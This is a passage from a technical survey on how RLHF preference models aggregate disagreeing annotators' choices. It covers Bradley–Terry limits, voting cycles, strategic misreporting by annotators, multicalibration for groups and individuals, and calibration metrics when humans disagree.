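Aid information is worth more than twice as much on average as the other content, but it loses the vote by four to one. The fitted model scores the other content 1.39 higher, which corresponds to a prediction that 80% of users will prefer it. 80% do, so the model is perfectly calibrated for the pool. A reliability diagram would show nothing wrong, because the model predicts the votes correctly and the votes don't record how much each user cares.

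The language model is then tuned on those scores. If it starts out giving both answers equally often and β is 1, it ends up giving aid information 20% of the time, for an average value of 1.04. With β at 0.1, it gives aid information about once in a million answers, and the average falls to 0.8. The average would be 2 if the model always gave aid information.

More votes wouldn't help. If the minority valued aid information at 3 instead of 10, the information's average value would fall to 0.6 and the other content would then be the better choice, but the votes would be the same. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such choices can always rank options correctly by their average value.

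Choices reveal something about how strong preferences are if people choose less consistently when they care less. Halpern and colleagues report that when each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the more reliably annotators pick the answer they like even slightly better, the more average value a model trained on their choices can lose in the worst case. They also report that two comparisons per annotator, but not one, can distinguish an indifferent population from a population split between strong opposing views, under fairly mild conditions. The time an annotator takes to choose can also indicate how strong a preference is.

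It isn't obvious that a developer should want the highest average. Maximizing it requires comparing one person's 10 with another person's 1, and gives the most influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues think regression on stated utilities might do better than votes in the college case, but they warn that catering to the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Borda count limits that influence because it uses only each person's ranking of the answers.

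### Votes that no scores can fit

A Bradley–Terry model can match any vote share short of unanimity between two answers, but with three, disagreement among annotators can be enough to make it miscalibrated. Suppose 60% of annotators like detail and rank a long answer above a medium one and the medium one above a short one, while the other 40% rank them in reverse. The longer answer's true vote share is then 60% in every pair.

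| Pair | True vote share | Prediction when annotators compare all pairs | Prediction when nobody compares long with short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long over medium | 60% | 57% | 60% |
| Medium over short | 60% | 57% | 60% |
| Long over short | 60% | 63% | 69% |

A prediction of 60% requires a score difference of 0.41. If the long answer scores 0.41 above the medium one, and the medium one scores 0.41 above the short one, then the long answer must score 0.81 above the short one, which gives a prediction of 69%. The best fit spreads the error over all three pairs. For the long answer, it predicts 57% and 63%, which average to the true 60%. The equation behind the Borda theorem guarantees only that the average is correct. An error of 3 percentage points is small, but neither more data nor a larger network would remove it.

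In the last column of the table, the data contain only two of the three pairs. The model fits those two perfectly but is 9 points overconfident on the third. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that the fitted scores depend on which comparisons are in the dataset.

The error can also rank the wrong answer first. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Across everyone's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2. The fitted model therefore scores red highest and gives blue only a 42% chance of beating red, although three of the five people prefer blue.

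Green causes this reversal. All five people like it less than red, and without it the model would correctly give blue 60%. So the scores of two good answers can depend on which bad answers are included, and how many. This matters for language models because the answers sampled from them are often near-copies of one another. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that adding near-copies can shift Bradley–Terry scores, and a partial fix that gives less weight to answers with many others like them.

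Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a test for whether any scores can fit three vote shares. The test converts each share into the score difference that would produce it, then adds the differences for a over b, b over c, and c over a. Scores can fit the shares only if the sum is zero. For the three answer lengths, it is 0.41. In their example, two thirds of annotators prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a, and the sum is 2.08. Three equal groups can produce such a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle, even if each group ranks the answers consistently. A Bradley–Terry model fits this cycle best by scoring all three answers equally, which predicts 50% for every pair. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) separates such cycles, which no scores can put in the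 right order, from votes like those on answer length, which scores can order but the Bradley–Terry formula can't match.

Before scoring an answer, a preference model turns it into a list of numbers called a representation. Dong and colleagues show that a coarse representation misses differences that people care about, while a finer one reveals more conflicts that a single scale can't accommodate. They measured both effects on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot answers. As the representation grew finer, the error from missed differences shrank and the error from conflicts grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. These tests used small text encoders with a simple score fitted on top, so they show that the effect exists but not how large it is in a full-size preference model.

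Another loss remains even when the predicted probabilities are right. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, consider a population made up of K groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry model and each supplying at least a share ρ of the choices on every prompt. They prove that the loss of a single Bradley–Terry model, however flexible, can't fall below

2 × ρ × K × (variance between the groups' average preference probabilities) + an entropy term

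The entropy term covers randomness in the data that no scoring function can remove. To illustrate the other term, suppose two equally large groups judge one pair of answers, and one group prefers answer A 90% of the time and the other 30%. The variance between the groups' rates is 0.09, so a single model's loss is at least 0.18 higher than that of a model that receives the group as an input. The exact gap for the best single model is about 0.21. That model predicts 60%, the true vote share, so it is perfectly calibrated for the pool even though its prediction is off by 30 points for each group.

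### Majority labels

When several annotators judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. A pair with a 60% vote then gets the same label as a unanimous one. The log loss would have been lowest at a prediction of 60% if every vote had been kept, but now it keeps falling as the prediction approaches 100%. In the college example, the model would learn that everybody prefers the other content.

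Training on majority labels also changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry fitting then ranks answers by how many of the others they beat in a majority vote, known as the Copeland rule. This isn't always worse. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so majority labels would put it back on top. But the model would no longer reflect how close the votes were.

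*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two datasets whose owners had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

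The researchers then trained one Bradley–Terry model on majority labels and another on every individual label, and tested both on 500 new pairs from each dataset. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, the majority-label model gave its favoured answer a 79% chance on average. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it still gave 66%. The model trained on all labels gave 67% and 58%. It was less confident about ties, but also less confident about clear cases, and the gap between the two narrowed from 13 points to 9. (The averages for ties can't reach 50% unless every prediction does, because they always refer to whichever answer the model favoured.)

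With both kinds of training, score differences were similar for pairs where annotators disagreed and pairs where they strongly agreed. Keeping all the votes reduces overconfidence, but it doesn't by itself teach a model to recognise a divisive pair it hasn't seen before. Researchers have tried to address this with distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of values for each answer, and with ensembles of models.

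### The incentive to misreport

Under Borda count, people can gain by misstating their preferences. In the colour example, the three people who like blue best also prefer red to green. If two of them claim to prefer green to red, red's wins drop from 7 to 5, blue keeps its 6, and the fitted model scores blue highest. Their answers about blue are still true, so checking those answers would not reveal the misstatement.

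Methods designed for diverse preferences have the same weakness. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined two such methods, one that maximises average welfare and one that protects the worst-off annotator, and found that both can reward misreporting. When the method maximises average welfare, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case eliminate almost all of the achievable welfare by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

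Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that never rewards misreporting will, in some cases, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of annotators. Their proof uses a classic result from voting theory, which shows that such a method must in effect either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Under extra assumptions, they avoid this limit by fitting each annotator's preferences separately and taking the median, which leaves only a small incentive to misreport.

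Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, that the model faces the same mix of comparisons in use as in training, and that it chooses between two answers at random, using its predicted probabilities. Under these assumptions, ordinary pooled training affects people's welfare exactly as if the model drew an annotator at random for each comparison and followed that person's choice. If annotators always choose the answer they like better, nobody gains by lying.

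The two conclusions differ because they assume different uses of the scores. If the model picks answers according to its predicted probabilities, each colour's total share of wins matches its share of the votes, so the two liars only shift wins from red to green, which they like less. If the model gives only the top-scoring answer, their lie changes that answer from red to blue. Tuning with a low β is closer to the second case, so the reassuring result mostly doesn't apply when developers tune hard for high scores.

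These incentives are theoretical. One crowdworker among the thousands behind a dataset like Community Alignment has little influence over the result and no obvious reason to try to sway it. An organised group on a website where anyone can vote would have more influence and more reason to use it.

### The case for a single model

There are still good reasons to train one preference model on everyone's choices. Pooling the choices averages out mistakes, people agree on many tasks, and a single model is simple to train and needs no personal information about the user.

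A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues supports the argument from noise. It shows that a single model ranks answers by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same, not too unusual, distribution for every answer. Careless clicks and passing moods might come close to meeting these conditions. A taste for short answers does not meet them, because it pushes a person's choices the same way on every pair that differs in length. The college example also fails the conditions, because most of the variation concerns one answer, the aid information.

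To find out which kind of disagreement is more common, Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of divisive pairs and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, in 14% and 24%. The researchers attributed more than three quarters of disagreements to individual taste or differing interpretations. They inferred this from the texts without asking the annotators, and the inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found in other datasets suggest that some apparent differences in taste would disappear if annotators were asked again. Even so, disagreement is probably not mostly noise.

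The argument from consensus is stronger. By the same count, annotators did not substantially disagree on 61% of MultiPref pairs and 76% of HelpSteer2 pairs, and one score per answer loses little information about those pairs. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people who judged how to allocate donated kidneys or distribute donated food differed mostly in how strongly they felt, and much less in which option they favoured. People in the Community Alignment dataset did favour different options, partly because many of the answers were written to express different values. The dataset therefore overstates how often people disagree about everyday requests.

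A single model can also handle some disagreement by using clues in the prompt, as a model could have done with the original helpfulness and harmlessness data. Larger models seem to handle disagreement better. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained preference models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on data with diverse preferences, and found that the diversity hurt the larger models' performance less, given enough data. This is consistent with larger models making better use of context, but even a larger model has no access to a student's income if the student doesn't mention it.

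Under Wojtowicz and colleagues' assumptions, pooled training amounts to a lottery in which every annotator has a chance of deciding, weighted by how many comparisons they supply. Such a lottery is a defensible way to settle disagreements fairly, but it can still serve people badly, as with the 20% chance of aid information in the college example. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 Community Alignment annotators, using 15 features of the answers, and calculated how each would fare under different rules. Pooled training left some of them worse off than a model that chose between answers at random. The rule that maximised average welfare did too, so Borda count isn't the only cause. The researchers could prevent such harm by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone, but average welfare then fell, mostly because accommodating a small number of annotators' preferences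 reduced everyone else's welfare.

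## Calibration for the whole pool, for groups and for individuals

One preference model trained on everyone's choices can still predict how the pool will choose, whatever else it loses. The helpfulness model that Bai and colleagues trained at Anthropic in 2022 did this very well, though about 20 crowdworkers supplied some 80% of its data in an early phase of the project. The researchers had recruited these experienced US workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks. They read the most prolific workers' conversations and kept working with those whose writing was varied and sophisticated, guessing that people who write well also judge answers well. They did not select workers for agreeing with them.

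Bai and colleagues later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 test pairs. The two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers called this agreement poor by the standard of similar projects. They also suspected that the sample wasn't typical, because their preference model did worse on it than on the full test set.

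A model can be well calibrated even when people often disagree. If people split 76 to 24 on every pair of responses, two people picked at random will agree 0.76² + 0.24² = 63.5% of the time, and a model that always gives the majority's choice a 76% probability is perfectly calibrated. Calibration only means that the model's probabilities are right for the people who supplied the choices, which is why Bai and colleagues limited their conclusion to users whom their crowdworkers represented well.

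### One prediction for two groups

An invented example shows how much that condition can matter. Suppose 80% of the annotators belong to group A and 20% to group B, and all of them judge equally often. For one pair of answers, 90% of A and 20% of B prefer the first. The share for the whole pool is then

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%

| Whose choices | Share preferring the first answer | Error of a 76% prediction |
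|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 76% | None |
| Group A | 90% | 14 points too low |
| Group B | 20% | 56 points too high |
| A public split evenly between A and B | 55% | 21 points too high |

The error for B is four times the error for A because A has four times as many members, which pulls the average towards A. For B, the model even favours the wrong answer.

The public is split almost evenly, with 55% preferring the first answer. The model also favours that answer, but far too strongly, predicting 76%. A 76% prediction corresponds to a score difference of 1.15, and a 55% prediction to one of 0.20. Tuning on these scores would therefore push towards the first answer almost six times as hard as the public's preferences warrant.

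The model's prediction depends on each group's share of the choices, which can differ greatly from its share of the people. Suppose A consists of 20 prolific workers who make 80% of the choices, and B of 180 occasional workers who make the rest. The model still predicts 76%, but only 27% of the people in the pool prefer the first answer. Developers can reweight the choices to correct the mix, but no single prediction for this pair of answers can be right for both groups.

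### From group calibration to multicalibration

Group calibration requires predictions to match observed rates within each named group. Let f(x) be the predicted probability, where x describes the case, including who is choosing. Let Y be 1 if the annotator chose the answer and 0 if not, and let g(x) be 1 for members of the group. Then for every prediction p and every group g,

average of Y, given that f(x) = p and g(x) = 1, is equal to p

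A weaker condition requires only that the errors average to zero over the whole group. A model that is 14 points too low on half of a group's pairs and 14 points too high on the other half meets this condition, but it fails group calibration if the two halves have different predicted probabilities.

A model can be calibrated for each group and still make large errors. Suppose the example has a second pair, in which 20% of A and 90% of B prefer the first answer, and the model predicts 55% for both pairs. Averaged over the two pairs, members of each group choose the first answer 55% of the time. The model is therefore calibrated for the pool and for both groups, but each prediction is wrong by 35 points for both groups.

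*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the same weakness in lending. A bank could predict that every member of a poor community has the community's average chance of repaying a mortgage. Its predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the bank would turn down members who could afford the loan along with the rest.

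Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration for every group in a large collection at once. The groups may overlap and don't have to match familiar categories such as gender or age. Any large enough set of cases can count as a group if a fairly simple rule can pick it out from the data. In the example with two pairs, the collection could include "members of A who are judging the first pair", which would reveal the 35-point error.

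The limits on size and simplicity are necessary because calibration for every conceivable group would require a perfect prediction for each person, which no one can learn from a small sample. Anyone who has seen the answers can also always find a set of people who, by chance, chose an answer more often than predicted. Considering only groups that a rule can identify in advance keeps such accidents from counting as errors.

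### How the correction works

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, give a version of the algorithm that enforces multicalibration on an existing model:

1. Round all predictions to a grid, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on.
2. For each combination of a group and a predicted value, find the gap between the prediction and the observed rate.
3. Pick the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of the data.
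4. Shift the predictions in that combination by the gap, round them again, and start over from step 2 until the error for every group is within a chosen tolerance.

In the 80/20 example, with a grid fine enough to include 76%, the weighted squared gap is 0.8 × 0.14² = 0.016 for A and 0.2 × 0.56² = 0.063 for B. The algorithm therefore corrects B's prediction to 20% first, then A's to 90%. Two steps are enough because nobody belongs to both groups.

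Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, points out that correcting each group separately fails once groups overlap. Suppose a model predicts 65% for everyone, but women choose the answer 75% of the time, and so do people over 45. Half of the women are over 45. Adding 10 points for each group puts the older women at 85% and the younger ones at 75%. The average prediction for women is now 80%, 5 points too high. Checking the groups repeatedly reveals such side effects.

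If the tolerance is α, each correction lowers the Brier score on the data by at least α²/4, apart from rounding. The score can't fall below zero, so the algorithm always stops after fewer than 4/α² rounds, or 400 for a tolerance of 0.1. Because each correction lowers the score, multicalibration doesn't require giving up accuracy, at least on the data used for the correction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues stress this because many other fairness requirements do reduce accuracy.

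### Known groups and enough data

To apply the correction, a developer must know which groups each annotator belongs to, and many preference datasets don't record this. The developer later needs the same information about each user, because if the model predicts 90% for group A and 20% for group B, the right prediction depends on which group the user belongs to.

*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) describes a method for data that lacks group membership. It trains a second model to infer membership from other information, then corrects predictions for the inferred groups. In tests on California census data, this lowered an upper limit on the error for the true groups. The inference depends on information about the person, however, and a question about boiling an egg reveals little about who wrote it.

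Detommaso and colleagues' definition requires the average squared calibration error within a group to stay below α divided by the group's share of the data, so the guarantee weakens as groups shrink. With α at 0.01, the typical error is limited to about 11 percentage points for a group with 80% of the data and 22 points for one with 20%. The guarantee is very weak for a group with 2%, roughly the share of Muslims among PRISM's annotators, because the limit is 71 points.

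A stricter tolerance helps only if there are enough data. If a group supplies 20 choices and the model's predictions for them are spread over ten grid values, each observed rate is based on about two choices, so the algorithm will fit chance variation. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling predictions, for example checking all those of 70% or lower together instead of only those at exactly 70%.

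In Okoroafor's theoretical analysis, the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε for a finite collection of groups grows roughly as 1/ε³, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Adding groups takes much less extra data, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But this error, too, is an average over the whole population, so a small group can have large errors without raising it much.

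Okoroafor also proves that measuring the multicalibration error of a finished model can be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated one. The difficulty arises when the collection contains every group that some family of rules could define. A regulator with a short list of groups can avoid it by checking them one by one.

A separate correction step also uses data that could have gone into training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which, on some benchmarks, models trained for ordinary calibration on all the data were better multicalibrated than models for which part of the data was set aside for the correction.

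### Equal rewards and equal errors

Calibration is easy to confuse with other kinds of equal treatment. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) call a preference model fair if answers of equal quality get the same average score in every group, where the groups are occupations. They collected 2,000 scientific papers from each of eight fields, from physics to quantitative finance. Eight preference models then scored each paper's real abstract as a response to a prompt asking for an abstract to fit the paper's title. The researchers reasoned that a fair model should score the fields equally on average, because experts had written all the abstracts.

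None of the eight did. For every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly. The gap between a model's highest- and lowest-scoring fields ranged from 10% to 263% of its average score.

These differences don't measure calibration. Suppose an economist's prompt has two answers with scores of 3 and 2, and a physicist's prompt has two with scores of 1 and 0. The average scores differ by 2 points, but the model predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer in each case, and both predictions can be exactly right. In the 80/20 example, A and B see the same two answers with the same scores, so their average scores are equal, but the prediction is 56 points off for B. The percentages are also hard to interpret because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

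Average scores matter when developers compare answers to different prompts, for example by discarding training examples that score below some threshold. A field with low scores would then lose more of its examples. In the usual tuning objective, however, adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt does not change the best solution.

Song and colleagues' benchmark addresses a gap in other tests, which often assume that all groups ask the same questions. But it contains no choices made by economists or physicists, so it can't show whether a model predicts their preferences correctly.

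Equal error rates are another goal, separate from calibration. In an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are calibrated for both. The mayor of the rainier city could still complain that her city's sunny days were given an 80% chance of rain, while the other city's were given 20%. When groups really differ, a forecaster generally can't achieve both calibration and equal error rates.

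### Evidence from groups

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, November 2026), a study of cyberbullying, tested the limits of a single shared model. Five annotators had graded each Instagram comment as mild, moderate or severe bullying, or as not bullying. All five gave the same grade to only 4.1% of the 9,553 bullying comments in the study.

The researchers first trained a model on the majority grade for each comment and compared its predicted probabilities with the annotators' actual split. They used a form of the Brier score in which the split takes the place of a single outcome:

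| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority grades | 0.294 |
| The same, with all output scores divided by one fitted number | 0.182 |
| The same, with a 12-parameter correction fitted to the splits | 0.144 |
| Retrained on the splits, with the 12-parameter correction | 0.137 |
| Estimated best possible with five annotators per comment | 0.069 |

Temperature scaling, which divides the scores by one number to make every prediction less extreme, closed half of the gap to the best possible score. Retraining added little to the improvement in pool calibration that the corrections had achieved. The 12-parameter correction worked almost as well (0.146) when the researchers fitted it to a single grade per comment, because all comments share the same 12 parameters.

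The cyberbullying data don't record who the annotators were, so Bisharat and colleagues turned to EPIC, a dataset in which men and women judged whether texts were ironic. Men called 32.3% of the texts ironic and women 30.4%. These similar averages conceal a good deal of disagreement, because the majority of men and the majority of women gave opposite verdicts on 26% of the texts. The researchers scored each model against the men's judgements and the women's separately:

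| Model | Brier score, men | Brier score, women |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| The same, corrected after training | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on the full splits | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Calibration improved for both men and women, mostly because of the correction after training. The gap between them did not close. It was 0.037 for the corrected majority model and 0.038 for the model trained on the splits, a difference well within chance. The shared model gives one probability per text, so where men and women disagree, moving that probability closer to one group's view moves it away from the other's.

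Part of the gap may arise because a group with fewer judgements per text, or more disagreement among its members, gets a worse score even when the predictions are equally good. For example, if half of all women would find a text ironic and only two women judge it, the observed share will be 0%, 50% or 100%, so even a correct prediction of 50% will often not match it. Bisharat and colleagues also caution that they tested only one division into two groups, on a low-stakes task.

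To do better on texts that divide the groups, a model needs some information about whose view it is predicting. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) provide this information through value groups, which are sets of judgements that share an outlook. One person's judgements can fall into several groups. They form the groups by clustering the reasons annotators gave, by using an expert-written list of values, or by falling back on traits such as age and ethnicity.

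For preference pairs, they add the value group to the preference model's input and give each group its own temperature u:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/u))

A score difference of 1.4 means an 80% preference when u is 1, but only 67% when u is 2. The model can thus learn that choices are harder to predict from the scores in some groups than in others.

Parappan and Henao measure calibration by fitting a straight line to each group's reliability diagram. A slope of 1 is ideal, a lower slope indicates overconfidence and a higher one underconfidence. They tested the method on Anthropic's 2022 preference data, which other researchers had sorted into seven value classes, such as "Justice & Rights" and "Information Seeking". A model without value groups had an average slope of 1.13, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across classes. With value groups, the average was 1.00 and the standard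 deviation 0.06. Calibration improved with only a small gain in accuracy, from 61% to 64%.

The classes in this test describe the values at issue in a pair, not the annotator who judged it, so the result doesn't show calibration for different groups of people. A second dataset, of 990 chatbot conversations each rated for safety by 60 people, comes closer. Parappan and Henao sorted the raters into 14 overlapping groups by gender, ethnicity, age, education and country. The average slope was 0.74 for a model trained on majority labels, which is clearly overconfident, and 1.02 for the model with groups.

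The method has two important limits. First, when groups come from annotators' stated reasons, the tests assign each new judgement to a group by the reason the annotator gave for it. That reason often reveals the verdict, and a developer usually won't have it before the user has seen an answer. Second, calibration carried over unevenly from one way of grouping to another. A model trained on groups formed from people's reasons was well calibrated for most of the expert-defined values that were common in the data, but poorly calibrated for the rare ones. The researchers could not measure calibration for one value, "stimulation", because it had very few judgements, all with the same label.

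### Calibration for one person

Checking calibration for individuals takes still more data per person. People usually judge a pair only once, and one choice is not enough to test a prediction of 70%, so researchers have to average over many judgements by the same person. If a model predicts 76% for every comparison someone makes, the observed rate over 67 comparisons, the typical number in the Community Alignment dataset, has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With PRISM's 19 comparisons, the margin is about 19 points.

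Ratings contain more information than choices, but people use rating scales differently. One annotator gives 90 to any decent answer, while another rarely goes above 60. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper from June, corrects for such habits without retraining the preference model. The method fits a straight line for each annotator:

rating = a × score + b + error

The offset b reflects how generous the annotator is, and the slope a how strongly their ratings respond to a difference in the model's scores. With only a few ratings, such a line mostly fits noise. Raj therefore moves each annotator's estimate towards the average for all annotators, a classical technique called shrinkage:

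corrected value = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance between annotators, or how much they really differ, and V is the uncertainty of one annotator's own estimate. As a person gives more ratings, V shrinks and their own estimate gets more weight. Raj's figures for PRISM give an ω of about 0.5 for the offset after 5 ratings and 0.8 after 20. If someone's ratings are 20 points above the average line, the method raises its predictions for that person by about 10 points after 5 ratings and 16 after 20.

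Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM annotators, predicting ratings that the fitting had not used:

| Correction | Typical error on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each annotator | 23.7 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.3 |

Shrinkage lowered the error by 8.6% compared with one line for everyone. The gain fell to 5.9% when Raj used a stricter test that held out whole conversations. On that test, a more elaborate method that sorts users into learned types lowered the error by 8.1%. Most of the error remains with all these methods, and some of it probably can't be corrected, because some PRISM annotators rated near-identical answers so differently on different occasions.

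The correction also does less for preference predictions than the 8.6% suggests. Correcting only the offsets already gave a gain of 7.5%, and an offset gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the preference model's scores so that they carried no information. That part of the gain comes from learning who is generous. But the offset is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels:

rating of A − rating of B = a × (score of A − score of B)

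Only the slope can change the predicted preference, and a positive slope keeps the same answer ahead, so accuracy on pairs was 68.3% both before and after. Log loss on pairs improved by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero, so a minority of pairs accounted for the gain.

The method needs about five ratings per person before it beats a single line for everyone, and with three it does worse. It also made predictions worse for 28% of the annotators. The method moves annotators with few ratings furthest towards the average, and Raj warns that if they come mainly from underrepresented populations, the correction will erase real differences in those groups.

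Results also depended on the underlying language model. On PRISM and on the harm ratings in PluriHarms, the correction helped with all three preference models that Raj tried. It was less reliable on HelpSteer2, where Raj had no annotator identities and treated five rating scales, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five annotators. After training on coherence ratings, the correction cut the error on coherence by 42% for a model built on Phi-3, but increased it by 171% for one built on Llama 3 and by 110% for one built on Yi. The scores from the Llama 3 and Yi models had bunched in a narrow range, although Raj does not claim that this caused the failure. Since the five "annotators" were not people, this test shows that the method can break down numerically but provides little evidence about how well it handles human differences.

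Raj also found that correcting ratings by demographic group could not replace correcting them for each person. Of six traits (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English), only gender had a statistically reliable link with how people used the scale, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in offsets. Calibrating by group would therefore leave nearly all of these differences uncorrected. Groups can still judge differently, as men and women did in the irony data.

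## Measuring calibration when annotators disagree

In the cyberbullying study, Bisharat and colleagues compared predictions with how annotators' votes split. Most calibration tests instead use a single label per item, usually the majority's choice. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that such tests give misleading results whenever the disagreement is genuine.

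### The case against majority labels

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's confidence in its favoured answers with the share of those answers that are correct. This assumes that every item has one correct answer. When annotators disagree, researchers usually choose that answer by majority vote.

Now take a model that reproduces the vote share of every item exactly. Its favoured answer is always the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%. Its confidence is below 100% wherever anyone dissented, and ECE counts the difference as an error. If every pair splits 60–40 and the model always gives 60%, then

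ECE = |1.00 − 0.60| = 0.40

A model that gives 100% for every pair gets a perfect ECE of 0, even though four in ten annotators disagree with it on each pair. A model that matches the annotators' split exactly could improve its ECE only by becoming less accurate about people's views.

The problem comes more from the majority vote than from ECE itself. If the tester instead uses one randomly drawn annotator's choice for each pair, that annotator will choose the favoured answer in about 60% of pairs, and the model that predicts 60% will have an ECE close to zero. Bai and colleagues tested their preference models on individual crowdworkers' choices, so the objection doesn't apply to their result.

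Baan and colleagues propose three measures that use all the votes on each item. The strictest is the distribution error, also called total variation distance:

distribution error = ½ × Σ |predicted probability − vote share|, summed over the options

For two answers, the error is the gap between the predicted probability and the vote share. If annotators split 60–40 and the model gives the majority answer a 70% probability, the error is 0.10.

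The ranking score is the share of items for which the model ranks the options in the same order as the annotators' votes. With only two options, it is the same as accuracy against the majority vote.

The entropy error is the entropy of the prediction minus the entropy of the votes. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 bit for an even split between two answers. A negative error means the model's prediction is less evenly spread than the annotators' votes. As Pavlovic points out, swapping the probabilities leaves entropy unchanged, so a model that predicts 40–60 when the annotators split 60–40 has an entropy error of zero.

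### What temperature scaling fixes

Baan and colleagues tried these measures on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes per item. Annotators read one sentence and judged whether a second was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In one item, the first sentence described a woman crafting a design on a loom and the second described her as sewing; 35 annotators chose correct, 34 incorrect and 31 neither. The dataset's creators selected items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so disagreement is more common in it than in ordinary data.

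The researchers tested RoBERTa, an older language model, before and after temperature scaling. They compared it with an "oracle" that outputs the exact vote shares:

| Measure | RoBERTa | After temperature scaling | Exact vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| ECE against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 62% | 62% | 100% |
| Average size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
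| Average distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The exact vote shares have the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling removes almost 80% of RoBERTa's ECE but only 15% of its distribution error. It can't change the ranking, because dividing every score by the same number preserves their order.

The researchers chose the scaling value, 2.0, on the test items themselves to minimize ECE. Scaling left fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer nearly exact ones. The average entropy error rose from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain.

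Temperature scaling works better when researchers fit it to annotators' votes rather than to majority labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, tested a larger RoBERTa model on ChaosNLI. They drew one vote per item at random, calculated ECE against those votes, and averaged it over 100 draws. Fitting the temperature to majority labels lowered this error from 27.8% to 10.6%. Fitting it to the full vote shares lowered it to 3.2%, and fitting it to a single vote per item did just as well, at 2.8%. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so one vote on each of many items is enough.

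Measuring calibration only against majority labels can also hide worse calibration against individual votes. In an artificial example by Tao and colleagues, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels lowered ECE against the majority from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised it against individual votes from 6.3% to 9.6%.

### The soft-label version of ECE

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, adapts ECE to vote shares and other labels that are themselves probabilities. The method sorts predictions into bins as usual, but compares the average prediction in each bin with the average vote share:

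SMECE = Σ (bin's share of all items) × |average prediction − average vote share|

For the model that gives 60% to every 60–40 pair, SMECE is 0. If every label is 0 or 1, SMECE equals ordinary ECE.

In Leznik's simulations, a model that gave the exact probability for every item had a SMECE of 0 but an ordinary ECE of 0.116. An overconfident model had a better ECE, 0.040. More data didn't lower the exact model's ECE, because the simulation labeled every item with a probability of at least 50% as 1 and every other item as 0, much as a majority vote does. Leznik acknowledges that if outcomes were drawn randomly, the exact model's ECE would approach zero as the sample grew.

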